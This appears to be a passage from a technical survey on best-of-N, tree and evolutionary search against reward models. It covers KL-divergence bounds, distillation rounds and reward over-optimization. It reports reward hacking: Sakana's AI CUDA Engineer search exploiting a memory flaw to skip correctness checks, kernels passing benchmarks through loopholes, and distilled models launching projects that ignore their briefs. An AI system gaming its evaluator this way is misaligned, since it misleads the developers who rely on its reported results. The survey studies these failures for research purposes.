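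In all these games, an opponent looked for the network's errors and steered KataGo into them. The games show that search can inherit an error from the network, even with enormous search budgets, but they don't measure how often KataGo's own search would run into one in ordinary play, where it is still far stronger with search than without.

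## How divergence adds up over steps and rounds

Best-of-N on complete responses selects only once. Many systems select repeatedly, either at each step of a response or over several rounds of search and training, and each selection raises the limit on how far they can move the policy. If later candidates also build on earlier ones, the number of candidates no longer limits how far the policy can move.

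### Selecting at every step

Suppose a response has T steps. At each step, the search draws n candidates from the base policy, keeps the one with the highest score and continues from there. Since a response's probability is the product of its steps' probabilities, the logarithm of its density ratio is a sum:

ln[ π_search(y) / π_base(y) ] = Σ_t ln[ π_search(y_t | y_<t) / π_base(y_t | y_<t) ]

where y_<t stands for the steps before y_t. Averaging both sides over the search policy's outputs gives the chain rule for KL divergence, in which the total is the sum of the average divergences at each step. Each step is an ordinary best-of-n selection and contributes at most ln n − (n−1)/n, so

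KL(π_search ‖ π_base) ≤ T · [ln n − (n−1)/n]

The density ratio at each step is at most n, so for a whole response it is at most n^T.

With ten steps and four candidates at each, the search samples 40 steps. Best-of-4 on complete ten-step responses also samples 40, but its ceilings are far lower. A search can also select among blocks of several steps:

| Selection among four candidates | Steps sampled | KL ceiling (nats) | Ceiling on density ratio |
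| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Once, on complete responses | 40 | 0.64 | 4 |
| After every five steps | 40 | 1.27 | 16 |
| After every two steps | 40 | 3.18 | 1,024 |
| After every step | 40 | 6.36 | 1,048,576 |

A developer selecting among complete responses would have to draw about 1,580 of them, or 15,800 steps, to reach a KL ceiling of 6.36 nats. Even then, selection could make a response at most 1,580 times as likely, compared with about a million times under stepwise selection.

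Stepwise selection is much better at assembling a series of mildly unlikely choices than at finding a single very unlikely one. Suppose a ten-step response has a base probability of one in a million, and the scorer always ranks the response's next step highest. If all ten steps are equally likely, each has a probability of about 25%. Best-of-4 at each step then picks the right step 69% of the time, which raises the probability of the whole response to 2.3%. If nine steps are nearly certain and one has a probability of one in a million, the probability of the whole response rises to only four in a million, the same as with best-of-4 on complete responses.

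The actual KL divergence is often well below the ceiling, because many steps have few likely options. If the base policy gives one next step a probability of 90% and another 10%, best-of-4 adds 0.10 nats when the score favors the likely step and 0.22 when it favors the other. The formula's ceiling is 0.64 nats in both cases.

Beirami and colleagues prove the KL bound for responses of varying length. Here T is the average number of blocks in the search policy's responses, so a score that favors long responses raises the bound.

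### What blockwise selection achieved

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) ran an early test on language models in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*. They trained a scorer to predict the final reward from an unfinished response, assuming that the base policy would write the rest. At each step, they sampled several candidate blocks of up to 32 tokens from a small PaLM 2 model, kept the one with the highest predicted reward and continued from there.

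In the first experiment, the reward was the length of the response, so there was no reward model to exploit. Selecting among 6 blocks at a time gave about the same length and KL divergence as best-of-50 on complete responses, with about an eighth of the sampling. The formulas imply that these responses averaged about three blocks, since each selection among 6 adds at most 0.96 nats and best-of-50 adds at most 2.93.

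Blockwise selection did worse than best-of-N at the same KL divergence, both on helpfulness and harmlessness and on summary quality. Shorter blocks generally lowered the win rate at a given divergence. One likely reason is that the scorer agreed with human preferences on 63% of test pairs, compared with 71% for the full reward model. But the KL figures for both methods were upper bounds, and the blockwise figures may be more inflated because short blocks repeat more often than complete responses.

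A simplified model in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* explains the savings in sampling. Steps are independent, and the response's reward is the average of the step rewards. Suppose there are 100 steps, and the base policy gets each one right half the time. Drawing two candidates per step, 200 in total, and keeping the better of each pair raises the average reward to 0.75. The KL divergence is 0.131 nats per step, or 13.1 nats in total.

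In this model, the stepwise search happens to match exponential tilting, which gives the most reward per nat, so no other policy can reach an average of 0.75 with a smaller divergence. Best-of-N on complete responses must therefore also move at least 13.1 nats, and the upper bound on its divergence only reaches 13.1 nats at about 1.3 million responses. The stepwise search moves the policy this far with much less compute. In a real language model, the steps are not independent and the reward is rarely a simple sum over them, so the reduction in compute will usually be smaller.

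### Repeated rounds of search and training

A developer can also train the base policy to reproduce its own best-of-N output, a process called distillation, and then run best-of-N on the new policy. If the training is exact, the combined effect has a simple formula. After one round, a fraction u^N of responses have an original rank of u or lower. The second search returns such a response only if all N of its draws do, which has probability

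(u^N)^N = u^(N²)

After k rounds, the exponent is N^k, so the result is the same as best-of-N^k on the original policy. Similarly, in a knockout tournament, the best of 16 winners from groups of 16 is the best of all 256 entrants.

| Rounds of best-of-16 | Equivalent single search | KL ceiling from the previous policy (nats) | KL ceiling from the original policy (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
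| 1 | Best-of-16 | 1.84 | 1.84 |
| 2 | Best-of-256 | 1.84 | 4.55 |
| 3 | Best-of-4,096 | 1.84 | 7.32 |
| 4 | Best-of-65,536 | 1.84 | 10.09 |

Divergences add over the steps of a response, but over rounds the total can exceed the sum. Three rounds of best-of-16 move the policy up to 7.3 nats, more than three times the 1.84 nats for one round. The gap is larger when the rounds are smaller. Twelve rounds of best-of-2, like three of best-of-16, are equivalent to best-of-4,096, although each new policy is at most 0.19 nats from the one before and these distances sum to at most 2.3 nats. A developer who checks each new policy only against its predecessor will therefore underestimate the total movement.

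*BOND* (2024), a method for distilling best-of-N into a language model, uses this identity. It recommends repeating best-of-2 because best-of-N with a large N takes a lot of compute to sample and is hard to estimate, and because repetition doesn't require choosing N in advance. The developer then has to decide when to stop, since too many rounds lead to the same over-optimization as too large an N.

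Alternating search and imitation is called expert iteration. The search acts as the expert, the network learns to imitate it, and the improved network guides the next search. AlphaZero-style training fits this pattern, with tree search in place of best-of-N. The network learns to match the search's visit counts and to predict who wins, and the next search uses the network's output as the prior.

The N^k formula doesn't carry over to tree search, but divergence still accumulates over rounds because each search implicitly penalizes distance from the latest prior, not the original one. In the previous section's three-move example, the closed form replaces the third move's probability with its square root in every round, assuming about 100 simulations per move, fixed values and exact imitation. The probability rises from 1% to 10%, then to 32%, 56%, 75% and 87%. Five rounds of 100 simulations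 therefore come close to the 90% that a single search reaches with 10,000.

A real search with 100 simulations would never visit the third move at its original 1% prior, so the network would learn to play it less, not more. AlphaGo Zero adds noise to the prior during self-play, which helps such moves get a first visit. The values also change between rounds, as the network learns to evaluate positions and its opponent in self-play improves. This kind of training is closer to approximate policy iteration than to repeated selection by a fixed score.

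### When the imitation is imperfect

Exact distillation would preserve the cap on density ratios, so no response could become more than N^k times as likely as it was originally. Real training doesn't guarantee this, because a network uses the same weights for every prompt. Training on the selected responses to some prompts can raise the probability of unselected responses to others.

Training can also fall short of the search it imitates. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) reports three rounds of search and self-distillation on a model that writes whole software projects, with attempts selected by whether the project launched cleanly. On 25 tasks from families held out of training, the share of clean launches rose from 8.8% to 42.2%. Before the first round, at least one of 32 attempts launched cleanly on 84% of these tasks, so a model that exactly reproduced best-of-32 on them would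 have succeeded about 84% of the time after one round. The first round added only 4.9 percentage points. Much of the shortfall is presumably because the model had to generalize from search results on other tasks.

A separate judge not used in training counted the projects that launched and also did what the brief asked. That number almost tripled, from 5.0 to 14.4 per 100 attempts, while clean launches, the proxy, nearly quintupled. Some of the added launches were therefore projects that didn't do what the brief asked, though both measures were still rising after three rounds.

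In *BOND*'s summarization experiments, fine-tuning on the winning responses, which minimizes KL(best-of-N ‖ model), raised the reward less than an objective that also included KL(model ‖ best-of-N). With the combined objective, the reward soon leveled off under one-time distillation of best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16, but kept rising under repeated distillation of best-of-2 or best-of-4. One-time and repeated distillation earned about the same reward for a given KL divergence from the original policy, which is broadly what the N^k formula predicts.

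In another experiment, on the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, the researchers compared two ways of updating the policy that the search samples from. Replacing it every 50 training steps produced the same reward as gradually blending in the new weights, but gradual blending gave a much smaller KL divergence from the original. So when the distillation is approximate, the number of rounds and the size of N don't determine how far the policy moves from the original.

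Repeated imitation also narrows a model, even without selection. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) proves that when a model repeatedly fits its own samples, its parameters don't change on average, but sampling noise reduces its expected entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are. Suppose a model uses each of two equally good wordings half the time, then refits exactly to 16 of its own responses. The split among those responses will usually be uneven by chance, and the next round starts from that split. The chance that two responses use different wordings starts at 50% and falls on average by a sixteenth of its current value each round, reaching 26% after ten rounds. A wording with a probability of one in a thousand will usually be missing from the 16 samples, and an exact refit would then eliminate it permanently. Some of a distilled model's KL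 divergence can therefore come from lost variety rather than from selection by score.

### Proposals that build on earlier results

In evolutionary program search, as in AlphaEvolve, the model writes variants of some of the best earlier programs. Suppose a good program needs 20 improvements, and the model has a 10% chance of making the next one whenever it revises a program. A single attempt from scratch that has to make all 20 succeeds with probability 10^−20. A search that keeps each improvement as it appears takes about 200 attempts, 10 for each improvement. If it reliably reaches the finished program, it diverges from the single-attempt policy by 46 nats, compared with at most 4.3 nats for best-of-200.

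If a search draws N independent samples from the original prompt, the probability that it returns a given program is at most Np, where p is the probability that one sample is that program. This bound fails when the search adds earlier results to later prompts. Summing the samples' probabilities still gives an upper bound, even though the samples depend on one another, but each probability is now conditional on the prompt used for that sample, and p doesn't limit how likely the model is to write the program from a new prompt.

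A weaker bound holds if we change the baseline to a model that revises its program G times without any selection. For a search that keeps the best of n revisions in each of G generations, the chain rule limits the KL divergence from this baseline to G · [ln n − (n−1)/n], exactly as for the steps of a response. For 50 generations of 512 revisions, the limit is 262 nats, which is too high to rule out much that a developer might worry about. Best-of-25,600, which draws the same number of programs independently, has a limit of 9.15 nats.

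A search can also train the model while it works on a problem. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison. Its method runs 50 rounds of 512 attempts on one problem and updates the weights of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, after each round. It chooses which earlier solutions to build on with a rule like AlphaZero's, but scores each solution by the best result built from it instead of the average. The training objective also favors the highest scores over a good average, since the aim is to find one excellent solution. A run costs about $500.

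One task was to write a faster GPU kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor, for an operation in the protein-folding system AlphaFold. The researchers switched off parts of the method while keeping the number of attempts the same.

| Method | Runtime of best kernel (microseconds) |
| --- | --- |
| Best-of-25,600 | 5,352 |
| Weight updates, every attempt from scratch | 5,274 |
| Building on earlier kernels, frozen weights | 2,061 |
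| Building on earlier kernels, with weight updates | 1,203 |
| Best human entry | 1,371 |

On this task, building on earlier kernels helped far more than making more attempts. It cut the runtime by more than 60% without any training, while training alone barely helped. Adding training then cut the remaining runtime by 42%.

Independent samples sometimes do well. On a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, where a lower bound is better, the best of 25,600 samples reached 0.380906. OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, reached 0.380965 with the same model and budget. Its prompts grew so long that many attempts hit the length limit before the model finished, so its worse result may be due more to the setup than to evolutionary search. The full method with training reached 0.380876.

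Weight updates make the divergence harder to bound because they change the policy that proposes candidates. Yuksekgonul and colleagues penalize distance from the original weights, but this doesn't cap the distance. They also set the strength of the training objective by limiting the KL divergence of its target. As with repeated distillation, a limit on each update doesn't limit the total divergence.

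A system that searches with a frozen model can still change its outputs a lot if another part of it learns. In *HARNESSTTT*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026) train a second model to write the instructions, tools and control settings that a frozen model uses to search. With a frozen 9-billion-parameter model, this method beat OpenEvolve on all eleven benchmark tasks on which they compared the two. The learned search procedures also worked with stronger models. The frozen model's KL divergence from itself under the same prompt is always zero, so its weights are a poor guide to how the whole system behaves.

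### The AI CUDA Engineer

A search that builds on its highest-scoring results will also build on any that score highly by exploiting a flaw in its evaluator. In February 2025, Sakana AI released the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models to write faster GPU kernels. An evaluator ran each kernel, compared its output with that of a reference program and measured its speed. The system showed the models earlier kernels, and one version grouped these by similarity and prompted the models to combine the fastest from each group.

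According to Sakana AI's own paper on the AI CUDA Engineer, the search found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that sometimes let a kernel avoid the correctness check. The company learned of the exploit after an outside user tested the kernels. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reported that, by February 24, third-party analysis had failed to confirm the claimed speedups. Sakana AI then made the evaluator more robust.

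Sakana AI doesn't trace how the exploit spread. But a kernel that skips work and still passes will look fast, and the search favored fast kernels as material for later ones. Once one candidate contains such an exploit, later candidates can inherit it. The company didn't compare the search with independent sampling, so the case doesn't establish that building on earlier results made the exploit more likely.

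Lange, Sun and colleagues at Sakana AI (2025) later examined the benchmark itself in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. They ran a new evolutionary search on 200 kernel-writing tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13 times, which fell to 1.49 when they excluded tasks with known flaws. Some kernels had apparent speedups of 50 to 120 times because they exploited loopholes. Each prompt contained up to five earlier kernels that had passed the tests, ordered from slowest to fastest, so a kernel that exploited a loophole could appear last, as the best example to follow. The team's new benchmark tests kernels on varied inputs and starting conditions, which makes it harder for a kernel to pass by fitting a single test case.

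## Why harder selection finds the reward model's errors

A response can win a best-of-N search because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. The winner's proxy reward is therefore too high on average, even if the reward model is right on average across all responses. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. Even so, with the simplest kind of error, the true reward keeps rising however many samples the search draws. It stops rising or falls only when the errors are concentrated among the highest scores.

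### How much of the winner's score is error

Suppose a response's proxy reward U is its true reward V plus an error X, where V and X are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and variances σ_V² and σ_X². If we sample N responses and select the one with the highest proxy reward, its average proxy reward is a_N · √(σ_V² + σ_X²), where a_N is the average maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution.

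Best-of-N sees only U, so the winner's true reward is on average that of any response with the same U. For normal variables this is a fixed share of U:

E[V | U] = U · σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_X²)

The winner's score therefore splits into

average true reward = a_N · σ_V² / √(σ_V² + σ_X²)

average error = a_N · σ_X² / √(σ_V² + σ_X²)

With σ_V = 1, the results are as follows:

| N | Proxy reward (σ_X = 1) | True reward (σ_X = 1) | True reward (σ_X = 3) | True reward with a perfect proxy |
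| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 0.56 | 1.77 |
| 128 | 3.67 | 1.83 | 0.82 | 2.59 |
| 8,192 | 5.38 | 2.69 | 1.20 | 3.80 |

When the two variances are equal, half of the winner's score is error at every N. The overestimate grows from 0.40 to 2.69, but the true reward grows by the same amount. Even when the standard deviation of the error is three times that of quality, so that nine-tenths of the score is error, more samples increase the true reward. For large N, a_N is close to √(2 ln N) and the KL divergence is about ln N − 1, so the true reward grows roughly as the square root of the divergence.

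### Rare, very large errors

The result changes if a few errors are enormous. Suppose 1% of responses trigger a flaw that adds a huge and highly variable amount to the proxy reward, and the proxy is otherwise exact. If the sample contains any flawed responses, selection picks one of them, and its quality is only average. The average true reward is about 0.99^N · a_N, which peaks at 1.53 with 23 samples, falls to 0.72 with 128 and is practically zero with 1,000.

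In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a more general result for selection that keeps only responses with a proxy reward above a threshold. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t. If the error is independent of quality and heavy-tailed, with a tail sufficiently heavier than that of quality, the average true reward returns to the base policy's average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, the average true reward grows without limit. They call the first outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The whole gain from selection disappears in that case, but independent errors don't push the average true reward below where it started.

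A KL penalty doesn't prevent this. Suppose the base policy's proxy reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³. Rewards above 1,000 then occur one time in a billion and average 1,500. A policy that raises their probability to 1% gains about 15 in proxy reward and diverges from the base policy by 0.15 nats. A policy that instead raises the probability of rewards above one million to 1 in 100,000 gains the same 15 but diverges by only 0.0003 nats. Using still higher thresholds can make the divergence arbitrarily small for the same gain. Best-of-N can't do this, because it can't multiply any response's probability by more than N.

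Kwa and colleagues then tested whether real reward models have such tails. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each of two open reward models, of 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and scored 16,000 sequences from a Llama chat model with the larger one. The scores looked light-tailed, though the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched directly for token sequences that the larger model overrates. The best one they found was so improbable under the Llama model that a policy using it 1% of the time would diverge from that model by 13.35 nats, while gaining only about 0.02 in proxy reward. Best-of-N would need around e^1340 samples to find it, but an attacker who can write arbitrary text may be able to find such errors without sampling.

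Clipping the reward removes the heavy tail, but it can create a new error if the true reward is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent with clipped profits, which would receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

### A proxy that is wrong at the top

If open reward models have light-tailed errors that are independent of response quality, more optimization would always help. But Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI had already measured declines in quality with more optimization in experiments with reward models. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on quality, because responses that exploit the reward model may have features that people dislike.

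Even mild dependence is enough to stop the gains. In one of their examples, quality is standard normal. The proxy is exact for responses with quality above 1 or below −1, and for the rest it has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The proxy is right on average at every level of quality. But a score of 10 requires either quality of 10, which is a ten-sigma event, or a mediocre response with an error of about 9, which is a 4.5-sigma event. Nearly all very high scores are therefore errors. As the threshold rises, the average quality settles at 1 instead of growing. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but very high scores favor the mediocre responses with quality closest to 1.)

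For a decline, the proxy has to rank worse responses above better ones near the top. Let g(u) be the average true reward of responses at proxy rank u. Best-of-N then has an average true reward of

f(N) = ∫₀¹ g(u) · N · u^(N−1) du

If a sample's true reward is g(u) = u − u²⁰, where u is its rank under the reward model from 0 to 1, then true reward rises with rank up to about the 85th percentile and falls to zero at the top. Choosing the highest-ranked of N samples gives an expected true reward of N/(N+1) − N/(N+20). This is 0.45 with one sample, peaks at 0.63 with four or five, and falls to 0.50 with 16 and 0.13 with 128.

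In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) present a theorem stating that the true reward under best-of-N either moves in one direction as N grows or has exactly one turning point. This gives four possible patterns: steady improvement, improvement followed by decline, decline followed by improvement (which they call reward grokking), and decline from the start.

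The theorem is stated for any bounded, non-negative true reward, which is too broad. Suppose the true reward is 1 for the lower half of the ranking, 1 again between the top 1% and the top 0.01%, and 0 elsewhere. The average true reward is 0.51 with one sample, 0.08 with eight, 0.94 with 500 and 0.01 with 50,000, so the curve has two turning points. A developer who sees the true reward fall at small N therefore can't be sure that it won't recover, or that a recovery will last. The theorem's conclusion does hold if g itself has at most one turning point.

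When the curve has a single peak, finding it is a simple numerical problem. Khalaf and colleagues propose an algorithm, HedgeTune, that takes a set of responses with both proxy and true scores, converts the proxy scores to ranks, and solves

∫₀¹ g(u) · (1 + N ln u) · u^(N−1) du = 0

This condition holds when a slightly larger N neither helps nor hurts. In the example above, the solution is N = 4.47, which rounds to 4. HedgeTune can also set the temperature of soft best-of-N, or the average sample count of Best-of-Poisson, a variant that draws the number of samples at random. Best-of-Poisson stays within 0.007 nats of exponential tilting when proxy rewards are uniformly distributed.

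In a synthetic experiment, a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model wrote 60,000 responses to one summarization prompt. The researchers treated the proxy as exact except among the responses it scored highest, where they made true reward fall as the proxy score rose. Even when this reversal affected only the top 5% of responses, a tuned soft best-of-N achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N at sample sizes of about 50 or more.

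They also trained small proxies with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labeled by a larger gold model. In some runs, they corrupted 25% of the labels. Each proxy then scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Where the true reward rose and then fell as selection got harder, tuning the selection strength recovered the peak. Some proxies' scores conflicted with the gold model's throughout, and for those proxies the best setting was no selection.

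HedgeTune needs samples of the true reward, which developers lack. They can get these samples from a stronger but more expensive judge for a one-time calibration, which is then only as good as the judge. They can also use preference data to run an ordinary search over settings. In either case, the calibration applies to the prompts and base policy that produced the samples.

### Balancing coverage against error

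*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) bounds how far best-of-N's true reward falls below that of any better policy π*, without assuming any shape for the reward model's errors. The bound depends on ε², the reward model's mean squared error on the base policy's responses, and on the coverage constant C, the average density ratio between π* and the base policy. If the base policy answers correctly one time in ten and π* is the same policy restricted to its correct answers, C is 10.

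For rewards between 0 and 1, and without constants and logarithms, the bound is

loss ≤ C/N + √(N · ε²)

The first term shrinks as N grows because a larger sample is more likely to contain a response as good as those of π*. The second term comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The average error under search equals the base policy's average of the density ratio times the error, so it is at most the square root of the product of the average squared density ratio and ε². For best-of-N, the average squared ratio is N²/(2N−1), which is at most N.

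With C = 10 and ε² = 0.0001, the bound is 10/N + 0.01 · √N:

| N | Coverage term | Error term | Bound on the loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.032 | 1.03 |
| 50 | 0.200 | 0.071 | 0.27 |
| 159 | 0.063 | 0.126 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.316 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 1.000 | 1.00 |

The bound is lowest near N = 159. If the reward model's squared error is 100 times smaller, the minimum moves to about N = 737 and falls to 0.04.

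Many different error patterns produce a mean squared error of 0.0001. The reward model could overrate one response in 10,000 by 1 and score the rest exactly. Best-of-159 would include such a response only 1.6% of the time, while best-of-10,000 would include one 63% of the time. Or the model could overrate one response in 159 by 0.126, which hardly matters at N = 10 but does close to the most damage possible at N = 159. The bound holds for every pattern, so the actual loss at any given N may be far smaller than the bound.

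Huang and colleagues prove that for large enough N, there are problems on which the loss of best-of-N grows as √(N · ε²), up to logarithms, so the rising term does occur in the worst case. They also prove that no method can guarantee a loss smaller than a constant times √(C · ε²), which is about 0.03 in the example. Best-of-N can't reach this limit in general. Even with the ideal N, its guarantee shrinks only as ε^(2/3), so the ratio of its guarantee to the limit grows as reward models improve.

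Best-of-N does better when π* has no large density ratios. The first term then becomes e^(−N/C), where C is now the maximum density ratio. When one answer in ten is correct, the maximum and average ratios are both 10, and the bound reaches its minimum of about 0.08 near N = 50. Benchmarks that grade only the final answer are of this type, and Huang and colleagues suspect this is why best-of-N is hard to beat on them.

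### Pessimistic selection

In best-of-N, the number of samples sets both the chance of finding a good response and the exposure to errors. Huang and colleagues separate the two with an algorithm that weights each response linearly by how far its score exceeds a cutoff:

weight(y) = max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β)

Here r is the proxy reward, β sets the caution and λ is the cutoff. These weights are the exact solution for maximizing the average proxy reward minus a penalty proportional to the chi-squared divergence from the base policy. The algorithm has three steps:

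1. Draw N responses from the base policy and score them.
2. Find the λ at which the weights average 1.
3. Go through a fresh set of N responses, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted. If none passes, return one more draw from the base policy.

Suppose the scores in the first step are 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1. With β = 0.2, the cutoff is 0.4 and the weights are 0, 0, 1 and 3, so responses like the third and fourth get 25% and 75% of the probability. With β = 0.1, only responses like the fourth remain. With β = 0.5, the cutoff drops to −0.05 and even responses like the first get 2.5% of the probability.

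No weight can exceed 1 + R/β, where R is the largest possible reward. This caps the density ratio regardless of the number of samples. The cap under exponential tilting grows exponentially in R divided by the penalty strength, so exact rejection sampling from a tilted policy can take a very large number of samples.

The algorithm's guarantee is √(C · ε²) + β · C + ε²/β, again without constants. In the earlier example, the best β is about 0.003 and each term is 0.032, for a total of about 0.095. That is half the best bound for best-of-N, and it doesn't get worse as N grows. Setting β this way requires knowing C and ε², which developers usually don't know.

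On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, Huang and colleagues ran both methods with up to 8,192 samples from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. The figures are percentage gains in accuracy over the model without search:

| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | Pessimistic selection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OASST (1.4B parameters) | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM (2B) | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama-RM (3B) | +12.1 | +12.0 |
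| ArmoRM (7B) | +13.1 | +12.4 |

The margins of error are about one point, so pessimism clearly differs from best-of-N only with the weakest reward model, where it mostly prevents a loss. The comparison also gives pessimism an advantage, because the researchers reported results for its best β but didn't tune N for best-of-N. Using a better reward model helped far more than applying pessimism to a bad one.

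Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argue that limiting the whole distribution is too conservative, because it holds back unusual good responses along with unusual bad ones. They instead penalize individual responses that look unfamiliar to the reward model. They train a small second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. On unfamiliar text its predictions are worse, so its squared error serves as a measure of uncertainty. The search then picks the response with the highest value of

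r(y) − λ · (prediction error on y)

where λ is now the strength of the penalty. This reverses a technique from reinforcement learning that rewards prediction error so that an agent will explore.

The experiments used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the OASST reward model and up to 512 samples. The researchers trained the predictor only on responses to GSM8K training problems, then also tested it on the harder problems of MATH-500 and on BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The table gives accuracy in percent, first at the best N and then at N = 512:

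| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Reward model and penalty | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K. On the other two sets, the search worked best with the penalty alone, which selects the most familiar-looking response. Adding the reward model's scores made the results worse on those sets.

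Familiarity seems to be partly a proxy for correct formatting. In one example from the paper, the response that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was a long, wrong solution that didn't follow the required answer format, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. For another question, the penalty moved a short, correct and properly formatted solution from 976th to first. On tasks where the best response is unusual, the same penalty could lower its rank.

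Accuracy also depends on which features the predictor learns to imitate. When Yu and colleagues used features from a randomly initialized network instead of the reward model, accuracy at 512 samples never exceeded 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for the best setting of their method. Larger predictors that fit the features more closely did slightly worse, apparently because they also predicted the features of unfamiliar responses well.

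### How much selection the preference data can support

These methods take the reward model as given. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how the achievable gain depends on the number of human comparisons, M, behind it. They find that the gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K)

where K is the largest KL divergence from the base policy that the developer allows.

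In their model, the true rewards of all possible responses are independent normal variables with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The upper bound has two parts. For the first, a standard inequality limits any average under the search policy: for every t > 0, the average of t · (reward − μ) is at most K plus the logarithm of the base policy's average of e^(t · (reward − μ)). That logarithm is at most t²σ²/2 for normal rewards, so

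gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

For the second part, M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. The data contain no information about the others, so choosing one of them gains nothing on average. At most, a policy can find the best relevant response among those in the data, and the average maximum of that many normal variables is at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

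A simple procedure comes close to both limits. The developer takes about √(2M) responses and compares every pair, which ranks them completely. For each prompt, the policy draws about e^K relevant responses at random and returns the highest-ranked one. This is best-of-N with N ≈ e^K, so the KL divergence is at most ln N, or about K. If the comparisons are noisy, the responses can be ranked by the share of comparisons they win.

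The law implies that K should grow with ln(pM). Since the KL divergence of best-of-N is about ln N − 1, N should grow in proportion to the amount of data. The law also implies strongly diminishing returns. If every response is relevant, increasing M 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the ceiling by only 37%, from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. This model labeled pairs of responses from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the researchers trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. Each proxy then chose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For each M, they recorded the highest gold reward at any N.

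With noiseless labels, √(ln M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks. When noise changed a third of the labels, it explained about 95% to 96%. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M. The results were similar with exponential tilting instead of best-of-N.

The evidence for the square root is weaker than the evidence for the logarithm. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxies, ln M fit about as well as √(ln M), and slightly better when the labels were noisy. Each fit also has only ten points and two free constants. The gold rewards for individual prompts were skewed rather than normally distributed, so the law seems to hold even when its assumptions are not met. But the peaks come from using the gold reward to choose N, and a developer without it would do worse.

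### When a typical reachable outcome is bad

In the model behind this law, a response that the data don't cover is average, so too much selection wastes effort but doesn't leave the policy worse than it started. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies a similar selection problem, except that an outcome picked at random from all those a capable agent could reach is much worse than the result of the agent acting at random. A robot with an untrained network falls over and does little harm, whereas a highly capable robot that maximizes an arbitrary reward would rearrange the world to suit that reward.

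In their simplest example, every outcome is independently either safe, with a small probability s, or unsafe. Circumstances decide which outcomes are attainable, and each one is attainable with probability q. The agent picks the attainable outcome with the highest proxy reward. If its choices are to be safe at least a fraction v of the time, the proxy must contain at least this much information about the true reward:

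(1/q) · [ v · log₂(v/s) + (1−v) · log₂((1−v)/(1−s)) ]

The bracketed term is the information needed to choose safely in one set of circumstances. It is multiplied by 1/q because different circumstances make different outcomes attainable, and we can't infer that one outcome is safe from knowing that another is. With s = 0.001 and v = 0.5, the bracketed term is about 4 bits. If each outcome is attainable one time in a million (q = 10⁻⁶), the proxy needs about 4 million bits. A comparison between two outcomes provides at most one bit, so developers would need at least 4 million comparisons to get an agent that is safe only half the time.

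The bound is demanding largely because the theorem treats outcomes as independent. In practice, a person who learns that an agent shouldn't delete one customer's files learns something about a vast number of other outcomes. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share the same reward, with q now the probability that some outcome in the group is attainable. They argue that q stays tiny if similar outcomes tend to be attainable under the same circumstances. But if a few broad features decide whether an outcome is safe, some member of each group will nearly always be attainable. With q = 0.5, the requirement in the example is only 8 bits. How demanding the bound is in practice therefore depends on how well judgments about safety generalize, which the theorem takes as an assumption.

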